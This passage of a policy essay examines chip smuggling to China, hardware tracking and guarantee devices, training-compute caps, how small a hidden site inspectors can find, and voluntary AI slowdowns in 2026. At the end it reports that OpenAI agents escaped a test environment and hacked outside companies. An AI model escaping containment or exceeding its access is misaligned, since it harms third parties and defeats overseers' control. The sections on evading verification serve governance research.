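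In the same statement, Amodei asks for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, including open-weight ones, and accepts that the tests would need China's participation to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because China has its own reasons to fear AI-designed biological weapons. The American government would then be asking for China's cooperation while refusing to sell it chips. Whether it can do both depends partly on how the refusal affects trust and the record of who has which chips.

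### How many chips have gone astray

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total in two ways. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left the legal supply chain, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this figure to account for allegations that may be false, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, guessing that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. The result is about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each one sells, which gives about 700,000. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

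The estimate of what share of smuggling is discovered is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch AI based its guess partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and gives a range of 10% to 80%.

Other estimates are similar, but they partly rely on the same work. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at about 140,000 chips. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces but warned that the sellers' stock figures were unreliable. The newsletter ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and Epoch AI reused part of the CNAS model.

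Customs records provide separate evidence of smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap would correspond to about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the price per unit of computing in the largest American smuggling indictment. Since this figure covers only the route through Malaysia, Epoch AI's lower bound of 290,000 does not look too high.

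On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He also maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules, Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Huang had previously said there was no evidence of smuggling, so his admission is strong evidence that it happens, but little evidence of how much. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, complains that senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to the Singapore company Megaspeed and got evasive answers.

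The Megaspeed case shows that chips are hard to track even with the manufacturer's help. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said that visits to more warehouses had accounted for substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Megaspeed's chips make up more than a third of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of suspected cases, but if Nvidia is right, almost none of them were ever missing.

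The width of these ranges is a bigger problem for an inspector than the midpoint. Suppose China joined an agreement and declared its chips, but left out 100,000 H100-equivalents. The declaration could still be consistent with all these estimates, and the hidden chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in under six weeks. Nvidia's sales records would not reveal the omission, because they would show the smuggled chips going to Malaysia or Thailand. Inspectors could still look at power use, since a single site with 100,000 H100s would draw more than 100 megawatts, which is difficult to hide. The lost records matter more for a rule like MIRI's, because it covers clusters as small as 17 chips.

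### What the controls caused

Chip smuggling exists only because of bans, and its volume seems to change with the rules. Smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips into China in the three months when BIS was blocking the H20, according to a Financial Times report cited by Epoch AI. Grey-market demand appeared to fall when BIS lifted the block.

Without the controls, though, Chinese companies would have bought those chips openly, and probably many more. The controls therefore reduced the number of chips in China but increased the share that outsiders cannot trace. Which effect matters more depends on the agreement. If inspectors must account for every chip, a larger stock with complete sales records would be easier to check. If the main worry is how fast China could build a dangerous model after breaking the agreement, a smaller stock is safer even when some of it is hidden. Today's smuggled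 chips will also matter less as they become obsolete, if new smuggling stops.

China's effort to make its own chips predates the controls. China set up a national fund for the industry in 2014 and published self-sufficiency targets in 2015, seven years before the first controls on AI chips. In 2025, after the United States allowed H20 sales to resume, China restricted imports of the chip. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Washington agreed in December 2025 to allow their sale. American conditions on those sales may partly explain the low number, but a government that only wanted more computing power would probably not have restricted the H20.

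Denial has probably still strengthened China's effort to make its own chips, since Chinese chipmakers gain customers who cannot buy from Nvidia. The controls on chipmaking equipment hinder that effort. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that they make large-scale production more expensive, and that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips, where they can get them, for at least the next few years. Denial has thus increased demand for a separate Chinese supply chain more than it has helped to build one. So far, smuggling has reduced outsiders' knowledge of where chips are more than Chinese manufacturing has.

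Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad, which was generally legal until November 2026. Megaspeed, for example, rented Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of the AI compute available to China. Rented chips are very different from smuggled ones for a future inspector, because a rented chip stays in a country such as Malaysia, with an owner who knows the customer and can cut off the service.

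The November rule could therefore make the tracking problem worse if Chinese companies replace rented chips with smuggled ones, though the rule is too recent for there to be evidence of this. The alternative was to let the rentals continue and require cloud companies to identify their customers, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* considers necessary for knowing how China uses compute. This would have preserved the information, but Chinese developers would have kept the computing power that the controls are meant to deny them. The aims themselves conflict here, so choosing a better object to regulate would not help much.

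### Location checks and remote limits

A chip that could prove its own location would make smuggling easier to detect. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a method based on delay. The chip holds a secret key. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with the key and returns it, and the server measures how long this took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets its answer within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, could not answer in less than about 17. (Belfield puts the extra delay for a chip moved from Europe to China at a few microseconds, but it would be tens of milliseconds, which is far easier to measure.)

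The owner can delay an answer but cannot speed it up, so a fast answer is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow answer proves little, because the network may be busy. The method also fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in another device in Singapore. If a smuggler disconnects the chip, the seller learns that it is missing but not where it went.

Other features would restrict what a diverted chip can do. Belfield describes built-in limits on the speed of connections between chips, which would do the same job as the slow cables in MIRI's draft. A stronger measure would make each chip slow down or stop unless somebody keeps renewing its digital licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a version with thousands of tiny security blocks spread across the chip, each with an allowance that runs down as the chip works. Ten thousand of them would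 take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors.

Ansari rates twenty such mechanisms for feasibility and finds that those most useful for verifying a treaty are the least developed. Once serious work begins, a reliable meter for the FLOP a chip performs might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. A few governments could impose the meter because chipmaking is concentrated, but that concentration is declining.

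### A check that one side controls

The Chip Security Act would start with checks on where chips are. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose from several options, including inspections, company statements and location signals from the chip. None of these three would let anyone switch a chip off. Rehman points out that the inspections need only be "periodic", so a dishonest owner could have the right chips in place when the inspectors arrived. Random or short-notice inspections would be much harder to fool.

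The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers including Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not comment. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators that Nvidia had already deployed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone.

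China had objected to this kind of tracking well before any law required it. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in the chip. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips, and American experts who had said that location and remote shutdown technology was mature. Nvidia answered that its chips have no back doors that would give anyone remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips do not have kill switches and should not have them, because hackers could exploit them.

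The regulator published no evidence of a back door, and it may have wanted to steer buyers towards Huawei. But its suspicion of American intentions was reasonable, since members of Congress were openly proposing the features it complained about. A location check is much milder than a back door, but Chinese customers will find Nvidia's assurance harder to accept once American law requires its exported chips to have features that help the US government locate them.

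Using a monitoring device to enforce export bans also conflicts with using it to verify an agreement between rivals. Each government has to believe that the device will catch the other side's cheating and do nothing else. If one government already uses it to enforce its own export bans, the other has good reason to doubt that it will do nothing else. The Act also covers only chips that leave the United States, so it would help the US government find chips in other countries but give China no information about the roughly 72% of AI compute in the United States. And if Chinese buyers avoid chips that carry the device, fewer of the chips in China will have it by the time an agreement depends on it.

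### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device that both sides could trust. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that has access to all the data and instructions going in and out. This "guarantee processor" could certify that training a model took less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the code, the data or the exact total. If somebody opened the enclosure, the device would erase its signing keys and might destroy the chip, but nobody could trigger this remotely. The whole design would be open to inspection, and the parties would monitor the device's manufacture.

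Besides verifying, the same hardware could enforce rules set by the owner, a regulator or a group of states, such as a limit on the size of training runs. It could also let a country run another country's best model on its own chips without being able to copy or alter it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the developer's government could make this access irrevocable, which might reassure a rival that fears falling behind.

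Publishing a chip's design eases suspicion of hidden back doors more than a company's assurances do, but it does not prove that a particular chip matches the design, so the parties would also have to monitor the factories. China would need access to TSMC's production, and the United States would need access to Huawei's. Each state would also have years of private access to the devices on its own territory and every incentive to defeat them. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. Ansari adds that putting all enforcement in one processor creates a single point of failure, and that nobody has established how much the extra processor would slow the chip. Ansari would accept devices that reveal tampering afterwards, as nuclear safeguards do, rather than require devices that no state could break.

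Control over updates is the harder political problem. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install new firmware about every three months or stop working. Whoever signs the updates could then shut down another country's chips by withholding a signature. If both governments had to sign, either could shut down both countries' chips. If each signed for its own chips, neither could be sure that the other had kept the agreed rules. Chips could instead keep running under the old rules when no update arrived, but security flaws would remain unpatched.

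The way the device is adopted may also undermine trust in it. Petrie and colleagues expect commercial demand for security and American export controls to pay for early development, with international use coming later. This is a realistic funding plan, but China might first encounter the device as an American tool for denying it chips, and the summons of Nvidia shows how China might react. Flexible guarantees are a promising design for an agreement that both governments already want, but they would do less to bring one about, and they cannot account for chips that entered China before the device existed.

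### Offering chips in return for safeguards

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would use the same control over supply as an incentive. It follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries export nuclear material only to states that accept international safeguards. An International AI Agency would certify countries that regulate their frontier developers properly, and members would sell large numbers of advanced chips only to those countries. A country that failed certification could qualify later by improving its rules.

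Tracking would come first. Each advanced chip would get a unique identity and an entry in a registry, which could begin with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. Every transfer would assign responsibility for the chip, and auditors would check a random sample. Location checks and remote limits would follow. Members would withhold chips from countries outside the safeguards only in the last phase. Buyers would have a reason to keep their chips in the registry, because those caught with missing chips could lose access to the next generation.

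Belfield concedes that the scheme would still reward smuggling, separate supply chains and ways of training with less compute. In 2024 Belfield thought this acceptable because most assessments found little smuggling and put Chinese self-sufficiency years or decades away. Epoch AI now attributes about a third of China's AI compute to smuggling, so that part of the judgement has held up poorly, though the part about Chinese manufacturing has held up better.

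The United States already sells chips with conditions attached. Under the January 2026 rule, a Chinese buyer of H200s has to secure the chips and screen remote users, but it does not have to test its models or report large training runs. Adding those requirements would bring part of the current controls closer to Belfield's scheme. It would also weaken the effort to deny China chips, because if China complied, it could buy enough to compete at the frontier. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI might accept that, but Amodei, whose main fear is a more powerful authoritarian state, presumably would not.

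China might not want the bargain either. Its government has already restricted imports of the H20 and wants its own industry to grow, which makes the offer of chips less attractive. Belfield expects the agency to begin among American allies, probably without China, and acknowledges that other countries may resent a few states deciding who qualifies. Even a registry that covered only allies would make diversion through Malaysia or Singapore easier to spot if those countries joined.

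### Containing states outside an agreement

Denying chips to other states fits more easily into an agreement that the leading powers have already joined. MIRI argues that a coalition could halt work on superintelligence even if some countries stayed out. Members would deny outsiders chips, chipmaking machines and remote access to their data centres. Outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete, and the coalition could use sanctions, and eventually sabotage, against a state that still tried to build superintelligence. Countries that joined would get supervised access to the coalition's computing power.

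Smuggling chips to outsiders would still be possible, but harder with both Washington and Beijing trying to prevent it. No outsider would have a chip industry like China's to fall back on. MIRI thinks a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would make it virtually impossible for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. The main danger would be better algorithms, which would gradually let a country with few chips do more.

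The argument depends on China joining the coalition, and MIRI says that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips have to join. The argument therefore gives little support to denying China chips now, except to limit what China could do if it refused to join. A coalition without China would have to use export controls much like the present ones to contain a country with about 2 million H100-equivalents, an unknown number of them hidden, and a growing ability to make more.

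## Low caps on training runs, and violations too small to detect

A hidden stock of chips matters more when the agreement's cap on training runs is low. Drafters who fear loss of control want a low cap, because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce something dangerous. But a developer can break a low cap with few chips, and small sites are much harder to find than large ones. If the United States and China could each cheat undetected, each might suspect the other and start a secret programme of its own, in which case the cap would encourage racing.

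### The caps in four proposals

The highest cap in the published proposals allows a thousand times as much computation as the lowest. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the draft by Scher and colleagues with three other plans from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues), and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre). The last column of the table converts limits on computing speed into H100-equivalents.

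| Proposal | Ban on runs above | Monitoring or licensing of runs above | Monitoring or licensing of computing speed above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 100 H100-equivalents |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 1,000 H100-equivalents |

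A run at the lowest cap would cost about a million dollars. It would be smaller than the runs that trained DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP), and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs of late 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The two lower caps would forbid new training runs as large as those used for models that companies already sell, while a cap of 10^27 would allow runs about twice as large as any known at that time.

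### Why fear of losing control favours a low cap

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the choice of 10^24 FLOP. Ideally a rule would limit what a model can do, but developers learn what it can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain it. They can estimate how many FLOP the training will use before they start.

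It is hard to know how many FLOP are too many. Researchers have found a regular relationship, called a scaling law, between the FLOP used in training and how well a model predicts text. Companies use it to forecast a large model's score from small experiments. But nobody knows what score would mean that a model could automate AI research or escape human control, and the relationship holds only while algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. It thinks the frontier models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in this sense but may have been close, so it puts the cap well below them, though it admits that this is still a gamble.

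Better algorithms strengthen the case for a low cap. Suppose a run of 10^27 FLOP would be dangerous with today's algorithms. If algorithms kept cutting the computing needed by two-thirds each year, a run of 10^25 would be equally dangerous in a little over four years, and a run of 10^24 in a little over six. Each tenfold cut in the cap therefore delays dangerous runs under the cap by about two years, or less if the recent trend is faster, as MIRI thinks. Once such runs were possible, governments would have to lower the cap again or stop the research that improves algorithms.

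In MIRI's view, setting the cap too low would leave a huge amount of value unused. The draft's allowance for existing models and its exemptions for fields such as medicine would reduce that loss.

### How many chips it takes to break each cap

The table gives the time each run would take on H100s working at 40% of their peak of 10^15 FLOP per second.

| Size of run | 16 chips | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
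|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 5 years | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 50 years | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 5,000 years | 800 years | 80 years | 8 years | 290 days |

MIRI's figure of two years for a 10^24 run on 16 chips implies that the chips work about two and a half times as fast as the table assumes, which is possible with less precise arithmetic. At that speed, all the times in the table would shrink by the same factor.

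A developer could break a cap of 10^24 FLOP in a year with about 80 chips. Breaking a cap of 10^25 in the same time would take about 800 chips, and a cap of 10^27 about 80,000. At roughly one kilowatt per chip, 80 chips would draw 80 kilowatts and 80,000 chips would draw 80 megawatts.

A lower cap turns a large class of smaller training runs into violations, but it does not make any particular run easier to hide. Training a model with 10^27 FLOP in a year takes 80,000 chips whatever the agreement allows. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a company could train a 10^25 FLOP model in a declared data centre, where a regulator would know about it. If the cap were 10^24 FLOP, a developer determined to train the same model would have to do it somewhere inspectors were not looking, and would favour the sites that are hardest to see.

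MIRI acknowledges that inspectors would notice 100,000 chips on a 10^26 run far more easily than 1,000 chips on a 10^24 run, but says it chose not to give this difference much weight.

### How small a site inspectors can find

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, ask which part of enforcement would fail first as the cap on computing falls. They divide enforcement into three problems. Inspectors must stop declared chips from doing forbidden work, make sure new chips go to declared sites, and find existing chips that nobody has declared.

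They expect the first two to remain manageable under a low cap. If checks on a declared site leave any doubt, inspectors can have its power cut, which works on a small site as well as a large one. The supply chain is concentrated enough for inspectors to follow each new chip from the production line, or to halt production at any factory they could not track. Both tasks would cost more as the cap fell, because more people could break it.

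Undeclared sites get harder to find as they get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs heavy cooling equipment, which is unusual on a building of its size and visible from above. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or a hotel, and at 100, nothing outside the building stands out. Small sites are also hard to pick out from electricity records. By one estimate, there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for a large inspectorate to work through. But a site with 100 chips uses about as much power as a mid-sized business, and the United States alone has millions of those.

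Inspectors could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, but far fewer below that size. If a government is trying to hide them, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could confidently rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be difficult to conceal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) expects inspections, satellite images and suppliers' records to help reveal undeclared clusters, but doubts that inspections would find well-hidden sites with strong security.

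A hidden site with 10,000 chips could break a cap of 10^24 in three days but would need eight years to break a cap of 10^27. A site with 100,000 chips could break the higher cap in 290 days. A government could therefore break a high cap in secret too, but doing so within a year would require a site close to the largest it could hope to hide.

Ownership records give another way to estimate how many chips could be hidden. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder. About a million chips would then be unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. However, ownership records don't show where the chips are, and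 Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15% of them.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic about the share that governments could find. In its Plan A scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI down. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. But the remaining 1.5% of today's stock is about 300,000 chips, which could complete a 10^27 run in a little over three months if they were in one place. A discussion of the group's *Additional research for Plan A* quotes its estimate that a Chinese programme that began diverting chips a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, in a future with many more chips than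 now. It does not account for the chance that someone finds the chips later. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

The figure of 10,000 is also less certain than it looks. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that it rests on a single open analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They say concealment needs more study. They do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, what would happen after inspectors caught a violator, or whether legal objections would stop inspections before technical limits did. They also leave out consumer chips, so the actual situation could be better or worse than they describe.

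### Whether limits drive development into secrecy

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect large training runs to take place in a few big data centres while such runs are legal. If an agreement bans them, violations will probably be covert, and inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites. This is hard to dispute, since anyone who breaks a ban has a reason to hide. Some critics go further and argue that limits would make AI development more dangerous by driving it underground. That would be true only if someone still wanted to build frontier AI under the ban and could do so undetected, and if the hidden work were more dangerous than the work the ban stopped. No government has been subject to a training cap, so the evidence consists of calculations, comparisons with other treaties and a good deal of judgement.

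Companies and academics would lose most of their incentive to do frontier research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment would reduce effort on it to 1–10% of its earlier level, if people took enforcement seriously. Most chip owners would also have little to gain from hiding their chips, since they could keep running existing models at declared sites.

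A government does not have to fear its own police. Once its rivals have stopped, a secret project has less competition, and success would bring a larger advantage than in a close race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) replies that well-informed governments would still prefer mutual restraint, because a race could end in war or in losing control of the AI. The paper describes the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does. In its illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the state it deceives gets 0. With these numbers, a state does better by holding back unless it thinks its rival is more than 89% likely to cheat.

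That tolerance for doubt depends heavily on giving the deceived state a payoff of 0. Katzke and Futerman themselves assume that governments regard being at a rival's mercy as a worst-case outcome. If the payoff is −100 instead, holding back is the better choice only when the chance of cheating is below about 7%. Inspectors who could not rule out a large hidden site would struggle to provide that much confidence.

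A breach on 80 chips would not give a country power over its rivals, because the resulting model would probably be weaker than those already in use. Governments would worry much more about hidden sites with tens of thousands of chips, which are just as hard to find under a high cap. A low cap weakens the agreement indirectly, by creating many possible violations that inspectors could neither prove nor disprove. A government that already wanted to leave the agreement could cite them as an excuse, and a nervous one could take them as signs of a larger violation.

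A government would find it harder to hide a project that needs many people. Scher proposes offering whistleblowers asylum for their families and rewards modelled on an American programme for reporting financial crime, which has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. These would work best against large projects, which need many engineers, technicians and suppliers. A site with a few hundred chips employs fewer people and leaves fewer records.

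Inspections also work better at known sites. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares hiding an unapproved run from on-site inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller seeing it. The comparison fits declared data centres, but an undeclared one would have no inspectors on site. For those, Scher looks to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, with no right of refusal. No member has ever used this power, so the members of an AI agreement might not use it either.

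Tracking chips from the factory is a better answer. Scher and Thiergart prefer it to searching for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make the chips. If all new chips went to declared sites, a hidden stock could not grow and would gradually wear out. Inspectors would then mainly need to search for chips made before the agreement began. Recent smuggling makes that search harder but does not weaken the checks on later production.

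A small project would also be slow. A hidden site of 10,000 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, about an eighth of a 10^27 run. Threefold yearly improvements in algorithms would close that gap in about two years, but if research had largely stopped everywhere else, the hidden project would have to make most of those improvements itself, with few chips to test them on. Many small sites could also break the cap together, so MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) widens the draft's definition of a cluster.

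Hidden work would probably be less safe than open work on the same scale. Katzke and Futerman expect a secret race to leave too little time and transparency for political oversight. Outside researchers could not test the models, and an employee might have to break secrecy laws to raise a safety concern. Fear of discovery would also give the project a reason to hurry. But companies already keep much of their work secret, so less openness would be lost than a comparison with full transparency suggests.

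The hidden effort would also be much smaller. If Scher's guess is right and danger is proportional to effort, secrecy would have to make each unit of effort 10 to 100 times as dangerous to cancel the ban's benefit. That seems unlikely, but danger may not be proportional to effort. If a single state project kept most of the remaining researchers and came close to superintelligence, it could account for nearly all the risk.

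A low cap would probably slow the race compared with today, even if some governments cheated, because a hidden programme would have far fewer chips than the industry has now. The conflict of aims is clearer when a low cap is compared with a somewhat higher one, which would also stop the largest runs but give governments fewer unprovable breaches to quarrel over.

### Bans on research

The research restrictions that Scher and colleagues propose would keep better algorithms from undermining the cap, but violations of those restrictions would be even harder to detect than a small training run.

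Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations used in two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips, an amount he calls "effectively undetectable", so limits on chips alone would leave much of this work untouched. The other half needed more computing power. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and several of the most important innovations give different benefits at different scales. A covert group could develop good ideas on a few chips, but to test them at frontier scale it would need a site that inspectors would be more likely to find.

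Under the draft, MIRI expects inspectors to compare any declared training run above 10^22 FLOP with a list of methods that existed before the agreement. A new method in the code would be evidence of banned research. This would keep a covert group from testing its ideas on monitored chips, though the group could still use hidden chips.

Inspectors could also watch the researchers, since there are fewer of them than chips. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and lists 28 measures for monitoring them. Full-time auditors could work inside AI companies, as government inspectors have worked at American nuclear power plants since 1978. Software could review code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors could interview researchers, who often keep written records of their experiments. Scher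 warns that some of the measures are not ready and others may prove undesirable.

Monitoring human researchers becomes less useful as AI systems take over their work. Copying an AI system that does research is much easier than training a human researcher, and a small model might run on a home computer. Scher points out that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but inspectors would first have to find the copies.

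A research ban would also deprive governments of information. Governments can now tell from published papers how quickly algorithms are improving, and so how fast a cap needs to fall. After a ban, only covert groups would know about the latest methods, and inspectors would have to guess what a hidden site of 10,000 chips could do. They could run a supervised project with similar resources to find out, but it might produce the methods the agreement was meant to prevent. But a reply in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* points out that algorithms, unlike chips, spread to covert projects. Open publication would give every secret programme the improvements it most needed. On balance, this risk favours some restriction on research if the cap is low, though the restriction would add a second set of violations that inspectors may never see.

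### Threats to sabotage a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence instead of a cap. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with strikes on data centres. The threat of sabotage is supposed to stop states from trying. One objection is that the threat also gives states a reason to hide their projects and protect them against attack.

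Katzke and Futerman described much of this problem before the strategy appeared. A government that believes superintelligence would bring decisive military superiority has to expect its rivals to attack a project that might succeed. To avoid an attack, it would have to mislead them about its progress. Katzke and Futerman doubt this would work, because rivals could detect a large project from its energy use, its suppliers and its researchers' movements. Even the Manhattan Project, despite its wartime secrecy, leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Extreme security would also tend to concentrate the project in fewer places, so a single attack could do more damage.

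Their answer is convincing as long as superintelligence requires an enormous project. If it takes 80,000 chips running for a year, rivals have a reasonable chance of noticing. If algorithms improved threefold each year, the requirement would fall to about 9,000 chips after two years. Open methods can't reliably find a site that small, even when nobody is hiding it. Threats would still deter large visible projects, but governments would have more reason to invest in small hidden ones.

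Hardening a site also makes it harder to disable, which gives a rival that is considering an attack a reason to act before the protection is complete, while the evidence is still poor. The rival might bomb a harmless data centre or start a war over a project that was years from success.

The draft by Scher and colleagues has the same problem, because it would also let members disrupt a project that other pressure had failed to stop. But under the draft, an accused government can admit inspectors to show that it is complying. A government that faced only the threat of sabotage might fear that inspectors would give its rivals a list of targets. Under either arrangement, threats are safest when the threatened state can prove its innocence, which is hardest when sites can be small and hidden.

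### Caps that inspectors could enforce

One remedy is a higher cap. Breaking a limit of 10^26 FLOP within a year would take about 8,000 chips, close to the smallest site that open methods can detect with any confidence. A limit of 10^27 would be even easier to check. But if danger begins at 10^25, neither limit would prevent it, and better algorithms would soon reduce any margin they had. The plans with the highest caps also still have to deal with small sites. Aguirre, like Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence for runs above 10^25 FLOP, which a hidden site of 800 chips could complete in a year.

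Drafters could instead use two limits. Each government would enforce a low cap on the companies in its own territory, and the agreement between governments would cover only runs large enough for foreign inspectors to detect. A rogue laboratory with 100 chips would then be a matter for the local police, and its discovery would not show that a government had broken the agreement. Rival governments would avoid many accusations that they could not prove, but each would also be free to ignore small violations at home. This arrangement therefore suits a government that mainly fears a secret race better than one that thinks a single run of 10^25 FLOP could be fatal.

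Plan A instead lets computing power grow but tries to hold back algorithms, so that a covert project falls further and further behind the declared ones. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, the researcher Tom Davidson objects that this piles up "dry tinder", because if the deal collapsed, developers could quickly turn a much larger stock of chips to the forbidden work. The AI Futures Project is considering a version that relies mainly on limiting compute, which it thinks would be easier to enforce.

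Tracking new chips from the factory would help under any of these caps, and governments could begin before they agree on a number. The world's stock of AI chips is growing so fast that, if new chips are recorded, today's untraced chips will be a small part of it within a few years. If governments wait until a cap is ready, inspectors will have a much larger stock to search for, and each missing chip could do more by then.

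## Pausing training and release while research and internal use continue

Training caps are still proposals, but in 2026 several AI companies said they wanted to slow down. Anthropic postponed its next large training run and withheld new models from general release. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted more time to keep AI under control and prevent misuse. But Anthropic's researchers kept working, and its staff can use models that the public cannot. If research makes up for the delay, such a pause gains little time. It may also make companies race harder when it ends, and leave a few of them with systems that outsiders know little about.

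### The slowdowns of 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that now has 1,386 signatures. They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the signatories, who included senior executives, wanted the tools in case a slowdown became necessary. One signatory commented that pacing would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

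According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had already forced the company to pause its model training.

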